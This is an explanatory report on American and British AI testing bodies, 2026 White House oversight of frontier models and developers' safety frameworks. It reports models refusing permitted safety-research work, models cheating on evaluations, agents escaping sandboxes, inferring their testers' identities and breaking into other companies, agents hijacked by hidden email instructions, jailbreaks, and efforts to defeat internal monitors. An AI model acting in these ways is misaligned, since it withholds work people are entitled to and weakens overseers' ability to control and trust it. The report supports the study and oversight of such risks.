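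Even so, there is good support for the view that the 2025 change was mostly one of name. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed what MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, calls the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The German Marshall Fund points out that the United States also stayed in the international network of AI testing bodies, with eight other countries and the EU. The network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its own name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which suggests that other governments were also willing to give up the word "safety".

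### Money and staff

Britain spends far more on testing than the United States, although most of the leading developers are American. Congress gives the American centre, CAISI, $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer estimated that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer also counted a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which raises CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

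Transformer still credited CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. A small expert group can run a good test but will struggle to run several at once when developers release models within weeks of each other.

### Which developers give access

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the number of developers with announced agreements to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta. CAISI had also renegotiated its existing agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

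The British institute was also expanding its access. The British government has agreements that commit Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere to working with UK AISI. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes Microsoft's partnerships with the US and British governments.

OpenAI dropped its unconditional promise of government access in April 2025 but kept working with the American testers. By 2026 it was asking policymakers to give them more money and support, ABC News reported. Companies seem to have been more willing to take part in outside testing than to commit to it in their frameworks. Taking part is a small burden when the tester can't delay a release, and a government test may reassure customers.

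Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the agreements require. Transformer reported that in the same month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The terms may have changed, or officials may only have wanted less attention.

### What the institutes found in American and British tests

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models or describe the results in its announcement, so no public list shows which models CAISI tested before release or for how long.

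Developers' system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results, provide some of the missing information. According to Transformer, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. UK AISI has more people and may have found more. But CAISI can work in classified settings, and a developer could not publish a classified finding in a system card. NIST said in 2025 that CAISI was working with both companies on the security of their products, so it did have access to them.

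UK AISI publishes more about individual models. In April 2026 it reported continued improvement in cyber abilities when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, according to a copy of its news feed. Its researchers also studied whether four models would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used them to conduct it. According to a summary by the website Nexairi, they found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. Refusal is safer than secret sabotage, but it would still cause problems for a company that relied on AI to check other AI.

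The value of that study's results depends on whether the models recognized that they were being tested, because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. Without prompting, Opus 4.5 Preview raised the possibility that it was being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and the models couldn't reliably distinguish the tests from real use. In other, less reassuring British work, testers put an agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to hide where it was running. Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

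UK AISI also reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in its evaluations. A model that finds the answer instead of solving the problem can look more capable than it is. Cheating also shows that the model will ignore the intended rules to reach a goal, which may be the more useful finding. Despite its narrower instructions, CAISI has published research on the same problem, one area where the two institutes' interests still overlap.

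The British institute has begun testing the monitors that AI companies use to watch models internally by trying to defeat them. This work addresses the risk of sabotage by the models themselves, rather than misuse by people such as terrorists. Anthropic's 2026 framework relies partly on such monitoring to manage that risk, so outside tests of the monitors check a safeguard that tests of the model alone would miss.

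### The American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's published results are much more detailed for Chinese models. The Action Plan had called for these evaluations, and Lutnick credited the plan when announcing the first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Later evaluations include NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers a model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI then assessed GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and worked with the UK AISI on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

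| Model and date of report | Ability compared with US models | Safeguards and security | Chinese Communist Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests; US models answered 8% | Four times as many false or misleading narratives as US models |
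| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 40% on one cyber test, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Not covered | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not covered | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Never refused to develop attack software, but no public hijacking attack succeeded | Not covered |
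| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the best US models | Did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks | Not covered |

An AI agent is a model that acts for a user. Attackers can hijack an agent through something it reads, such as an email with hidden instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American models. In a simulation, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

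#### How CAISI measures a gap in months

The "eight months" for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a statistical method designed for school exams. CAISI treats each model as a student with a level of ability, and each task as a question with a level of difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a 460-point gap that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that the American model closest in performance to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

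DeepSeek reported that its model matched two American models that were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a widely used set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test of moving software into another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions the developer has never seen. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes it harder to accuse CAISI of picking tests that made DeepSeek look bad.

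The joint test of Kimi K3 gives a better idea of practical danger. Its developer had announced that it would soon let anyone download the model. Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. When asked to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so with about 20 of the flaws. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack, so success there doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

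#### Are the results biased?

Lutnick used the 2025 results to claim that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His use of them invites suspicion, but CAISI's later findings were more favorable to foreign models than one would expect from propaganda. In 2025 CAISI had found an American model that did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. In April 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. In July it reported that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months before it, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other downloadable models.

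To compare safeguards, CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on rented computers but tested American models with their developers' filters. This is a reasonable way to measure the danger, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and strip out its refusals. It is a less fair measure of Z.ai's effort on safety, since Z.ai's own online service might have protections that the downloaded model lacks.

### Which subjects grew and which disappeared

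Both institutes' published work now centres on cyberattacks. CAISI also tests whether models answer sensitive biological questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. Both subjects were on the testing agenda before 2025, and they fit the administration's stated interest in national security.

It is harder to explain why CAISI did less work on Chinese propaganda. The Action Plan had asked for this work, and CAISI published results on party talking points and censorship twice in 2025. But its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 included no such results, and neither did its assessments of two models in July. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick about this in August. Khanna (2026) blamed unpredictable leadership and policy at CAISI. The administration restricted CAISI's reports in June, after the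 May omission, so that restriction can't be the whole explanation. CAISI may have given its small staff more urgent work.

In March 2025, the government had already dropped fairness and bias against particular groups from its official language. Loss of control is missing from CAISI's list of example risks, but AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, which made that risk demonstrable. NIST's news page shows that CAISI then published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

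CAISI also works on the methods behind company safety frameworks. On 24 November 2026 it invited comments, until 22 February, on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone with a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. Several capability thresholds depend on uplift measurements, and Anthropic gave ambiguous uplift studies as one reason for rewriting its framework, so a common method could be useful even if no law requires it.

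### Whether the American testers are independent

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, so it never had the independence of a court. Its staff did have some distance from the White House, a technical director and the freedom to publish, but each of these weakened in 2026.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Khanna said Fall had resigned, but also cited reports that the White House had ousted him. Since then the director of NIST has also been acting head of the centre.

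In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the president's new order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the administration's wish to involve the National Security Agency but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

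The pause was partial. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. ABC News also overlooked the centre's guidance documents when it said in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But by late November NIST's news page showed no newer model evaluation, and the two exceptions were about Chinese products. The government appears more willing to publish the weaknesses of foreign models than those of American ones. Security is one argument for withholding these findings, since a detailed account of an unfixed flaw can help attackers, but it is a better reason to delay publication than to withhold them permanently.

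The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The report also said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

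Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. No altered finding has come to light, and the published results on Chinese models include several that were awkward for the administration. Suppression is the greater worry because the public currently sees no test results for American models. If CAISI found a serious flaw in one and the White House withheld the finding to avoid embarrassing the company, the public would not know. By contrast, the federal government publishes the results of its crash tests on cars.

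Others argue that a closer relationship could bring the centre more influence and money. This is plausible, because CAISI has no legal power and needs powerful people to listen to its advice. When the relationship was more distant, CAISI played only a marginal part in the administration's June 2026 restriction of Anthropic's most advanced models, even though it had the relevant expertise.

The UK's experience suggests that closeness to political leaders is not the main problem. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from Britain's signals intelligence agency. UK AISI still published findings on American and Chinese models through the summer of 2026, and companies credited it with finding flaws in their models, though its position would look much less secure if the prime minister dismissed a director after four days.

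The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its annual budget to $20 million. A future president would then find it harder to abolish the centre or change its purpose. Transformer expected the bill to let CAISI continue much as before, with more stability and a little more money, but developers could still ignore its findings.

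## Washington's return to model oversight in 2026

Between April and December 2026, the Trump administration asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit access to new models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and obtained safety promises from six companies. If developers had weakened their safety frameworks because federal officials lost interest in safety, some commitments should have become stronger when that interest returned. These events only partly test that explanation, because officials focused mainly on one danger, the use of AI for hacking, and relied mostly on voluntary arrangements.

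### Why the administration changed course

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a new level of hacking ability. The White House soon asked the company not to give more customers access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials apparently feared that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without reducing the government's own access.

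In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article critical of the administration, Adam Conner traces the June executive order to the Mythos announcement. Anthropic, the company that had caused the alarm, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked closely with several agencies while they developed the order's approach.

The administration did not present this as a reversal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted its partnership with industry with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach", and listed the deregulatory orders of 2025 as part of the same effort. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* described a shift by an administration that had started as an AI booster. The Congressional Research Service saw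 more continuity, because the order was voluntary and dealt with security, not broader questions such as whether models share human values. Both descriptions are fair, since officials had become much more willing to delay a model, but for a kind of danger that the AI Action Plan had already covered.

In July, AI agents broke into the systems of real companies during safety tests. In one case, according to METR, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that by early August Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company.

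These break-ins came too late to explain what the government did in June, but they may have had more influence on the September agreement. Vetting the customers who can use a powerful model does little to stop an agent from escaping while its own developer is testing it. The internal controls and audits that companies promised in September address that problem more directly. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the break-ins caused the agreement. Conner cited the break-ins as a reason for Congress to act, and mentioned two new bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

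### The June order on early access

In May, Trump nearly signed an almost identical draft of the order, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The final order set the limit at 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

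Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

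- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who would use the model to protect critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. If a developer planned to give a group of power companies access on 1 September, the government could start testing on 2 August. If the companies then needed a month to repair the flaws they found, the public would get the model in October, two months after officials did.

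Biden's order required developers that used more than a set amount of computing power to report their test results. Trump's order gives officials access to the model itself, but only if the developer agrees, and it selects models by their capabilities. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

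Trump also included a clause against compulsory licensing, but it protects companies less than it seems to. It states only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement, and the order's general provisions leave agencies' existing legal powers intact. An agency with its own statutory power to block a model could therefore still do so. The general provisions also prevent anyone from suing the government to enforce the order. The export controls that followed ten days later, which Conner called a stark contradiction of the order, contradicted its message but probably not its text.

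Commentators disagreed about what was wrong with the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it outlined a workable system but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Heath's objection gained weight over the next few weeks, as the government showed that it could stop a release without a published rule.

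### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small group of organisations doing defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration felt that Anthropic had not taken the concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

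On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular transaction. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

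The letter stretched export law in several ways. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never on this scale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power already.

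An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic argued that the danger was small. When it repeated Amazon's test, many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. This is an argument about marginal risk, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all included in their frameworks as a possible reason to accept weaker safeguards. It evidently did not satisfy the government. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

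Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June by letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, but he kept the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to hostile users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

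Just Security noted that some observers suspected officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The government did little to dispel the suspicion, since it never published the letter. But Conner, one of its critics, conceded that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Two weeks later, officials also restricted a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, although they sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic a legal order.

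### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. The Information reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Axios reported on 8 July that the government had cleared the model for broad release, as Conner noted.

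OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. The company said it had agreed to the process because this was the fastest way to a wider release. It also wrote that the model did not reach the critical threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Washington was therefore demanding more caution than OpenAI had planned under its own policy.

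No law required OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two newest models. Conner argues that the export controls worked as a threat to every developer, and that Washington now has a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. He is right that a request is harder to refuse when the government has recently shown what it can do to a company that displeases it. But a true licensing system would require every developer to apply, and in June the government acted against only two developers.

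PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in an industry that had strongly backed Trump now missed Biden's style of regulation. Companies can plan for a known rule, even a burdensome one, more easily than for a letter that takes effect immediately.

### The unpublished testing framework

According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), the administration finished its voluntary testing framework by the early August deadline. On 4 August White House staff went through it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, but nobody else could read it. As Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out, this left researchers, legislators and allied governments guessing about one of the administration's main AI policies.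 The administration chose to keep the framework secret even though the June order required only the hacking tests to be classified.

Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed on the meetings. It applies only to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

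That preference affects which dangers the government can catch. A test just before release can show whether customers could misuse a model, but it comes too late to prevent an accident during training or internal use, which is when the July break-ins happened.

Two months later, in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is especially important for Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner also raised the possibility that officials, if they choose the trusted partners in secret, could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. No evidence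 has emerged that they have done anything like this, but the public has no way to check.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. The White House's later statement lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign.

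The companies promised technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the Accord was only "morally binding", though federal legislation might follow.

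The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced a timetable agreed with the companies. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

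A government task force negotiated these deadlines. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called Anthropic a "hostile party" in March. His presence gives companies a reason to take the deadlines seriously even though the task force has no legal power to enforce them.

| Step | What a company has to do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Nothing; it may offer the government early access | Nobody, because the order binds only federal agencies |
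| Export-control letter, 12 June | Obtain a licence before any foreign person uses the two models | The Commerce Department, under export law, subject to challenge in court |
| Request on GPT-5.6, June | Nothing by law; OpenAI agreed to limit the release | Nobody directly, though officials could have tried export controls |
| Testing framework, August | Nothing unless it takes part; then follow the rules for handling the model under review | Unknown, because the text is secret |
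| White House Accord, 29 September | Keep its promises on controls, monitoring, audits and board oversight | No legal enforcement; the White House can apply political pressure |
| Deadlines, announced 3 December | Create teams, hire auditors and adopt standards by the agreed dates | The same |

### How developers responded

Developers cooperated more with officials. On the day the government lifted its export controls, Anthropic publicly committed to giving officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, and to telling them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards. It also committed to providing staff and computing power for joint research, and to working towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

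The first commitment is firmer than OpenAI's current promise on outside testing, which applies only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. But Anthropic made the commitments in a blog post, not in its safety framework. According to Lutnick's letter of 26 June, it had also promised, while the controls were still in force, to work with the government on future releases. This suggests that the government can get access by threatening a company's products. It is weaker evidence that a friendlier attitude to safety in Washington leads companies to write stricter frameworks.

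xAI's June revision of its published framework, however, loosened more commitments than it tightened. Anthropic's revision of 8 July, a week after its models returned, did not restore the pause commitment and made its remaining promises to delay a model harder to trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some training that summer after their models misbehaved, but neither did so under a new rule that would require a pause the next time.

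Both revisions may have been nearly finished before the government acted. Anthropic's large rewrite took a year, and at that pace one that began with the June order would appear around June 2027. The Accord was only about ten weeks old in early December. However, OpenAI published its looser framework less than three months after Trump's inauguration. If the political turn caused that revision, it is hard to argue that six months is too short for companies to respond to a change in the opposite direction. The strongest counterargument is that a company can delete a promise quickly but may need months to build the safeguards that a new one requires.

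Washington's return to oversight may also have done little to change companies' incentives to commit to a pause. In the earlier worked example, a company gains from a pause commitment when it expects binding rules to cover all its rivals. Trump disclaimed such rules in June, and the August framework leaves out open models, including those from China, so a company that stopped work could still fall behind. The export controls did give developers a strong reason to fix weak hacking safeguards before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did a great deal of work on theirs, but neither company needs a pause commitment to do that work.

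Anthropic's position supports this reading. When it regained its models, it asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to every leading developer. It had said such regulation was missing when it dropped the pause commitment. The administration was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Such a law would test the political explanation much better than a voluntary agreement, particularly if it specified when a company must stop.

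The Accord could still reverse OpenAI's April 2025 decision to drop its promise of independent audits of its test results. OpenAI has now agreed to hire an outside auditor, but the published deadlines do not specify what the auditor will examine, so it is unclear whether this restores the old safeguard. Companies must also announce only their plans for technical controls, not the standards due in January, so outsiders may be unable to compare those standards with the companies' frameworks.

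## Frameworks and safeguards that held or tightened

Some companies kept or tightened their safety commitments well before the federal government returned to oversight in 2026. Eight companies published safety frameworks in the first month of Trump's presidency. Anthropic and OpenAI began using costly safeguards against biological weapons later in 2025, and Google and Meta added many commitments to their frameworks in April 2026. These actions would be hard to explain if companies had simply lost interest in safety when the government did.

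### Eight frameworks in two weeks

The Seoul summit did more than the new president to prompt the frameworks of February 2025, because signatories had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by the Paris summit of 10–11 February. The table gives publication dates from Zhu's collection and three features that METR looked for in its 2025 survey update. "Full-strength testing", which specialists call capability elicitation, means trying to get a model's best possible performance.

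| Company | Date in February 2025 | Conditions for halting development | Full-strength testing | How often to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (version 2.0) | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 10 | No | No | No |
| Cohere | 11 | No | No | No |
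| NVIDIA | 17 | Yes | No | No |

Google DeepMind was revising an existing framework, and the other seven companies were publishing their first. Trump had been in office for two to four weeks, so the companies probably did most of the drafting while Biden was president. But any of them could have held its document back. The US government no longer cared about the deadline, and nobody at the summit checked who had met it. The companies evidently still thought breaking a public promise would look bad.

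Publishing a framework takes little effort, but some signatories didn't do it. Zhu found frameworks from only twelve developers. Mistral and Zhipu were not among them, although both had signed in Seoul. Neither company is American, so the change of US president is an unlikely explanation.

Some of the frameworks were also weak. Every Seoul signatory had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't control, but METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, xAI and Cohere. A company that doesn't commit to full-strength testing can run a weak test and get a reassuring result. The number of commitments is a poor guide to their quality, since Zhu counted 42 in xAI's first draft and only 33 in Google's version 2.0. In December 2025, xAI's main numerical criterion for releasing a model was still a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK.

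Version 2.0 of Google's safety framework, published two weeks after Trump's inauguration, was one of the more substantial. It covered deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that differ from its developer's, and AGORA's summary mentions strategies for detecting and monitoring it. Google also named three internal councils that would oversee decisions, and said that red-teaming would inform updates to its safety cases. Seven months later, in September 2025, version 3.0 loosened some of the firmer promises. It replaced the councils with an "appropriate governance function" and said only that Google might update a safety case if it thought this necessary.

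Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA have not published a new version since, according to Zhu's records. That is weak evidence of commitment, because a company that has stopped paying attention to a document might also leave it unchanged.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 needed them but could no longer rule that out. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons of mass destruction, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

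To prevent misuse, Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Someone building a biological weapon would need help with many steps over a long period, so a jailbreak that keeps working is much more dangerous than a single leaked fact. Anthropic did not try to stop Claude from giving the chemical formula of sarin, for example.

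The main new protection was classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, ambiguous and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, worked with firms that watch black markets for them, and aimed to strengthen its defences within days or weeks of a discovery. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

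Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Employees who needed access to model weights now had to give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems where it keeps the weights. Because the weights are very large files, these limits slow down a theft and give staff time to notice it. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and did not yet consider them low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

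These protections required staff time and computing power, and they lost Anthropic some goodwill from customers. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of the company's employees, at the bottom of the 5–10% range its policy had predicted. The classifiers needed what the company called a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate requests.

Holden Karnofsky described the less visible work these protections required in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his account of the 2026 rewrite. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, and other staff had to handle complaints, judge exemption requests and make sure that partners selling Claude ran the same protections. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without its policy, but he is unsure the result justified the effort. He also worries that the emphasis on model weights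 drew attention away from routine security.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum did not see the activation as a sign of strength, and published *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* on the day of the release. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had indeed narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet. Anthropic then spent a lot of money to meet the narrower standard.

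Anthropic had reserved the right to switch off Opus 4's protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. Later tests were inconclusive, and Anthropic kept the protections even when it removed its pause commitment.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for users. It was the first OpenAI product rated "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). The rating applies to models that can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

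The evidence in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) was mixed. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But on questions about fixing laboratory procedures, ChatGPT Agent scored below the median scientist. Experts who tried it thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

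OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It argued that its previous models were already close, and that a series of small improvements could push a model past the threshold even if none looked important on its own. A company eager to avoid the expense could have used the same test results to argue that the model fell short.

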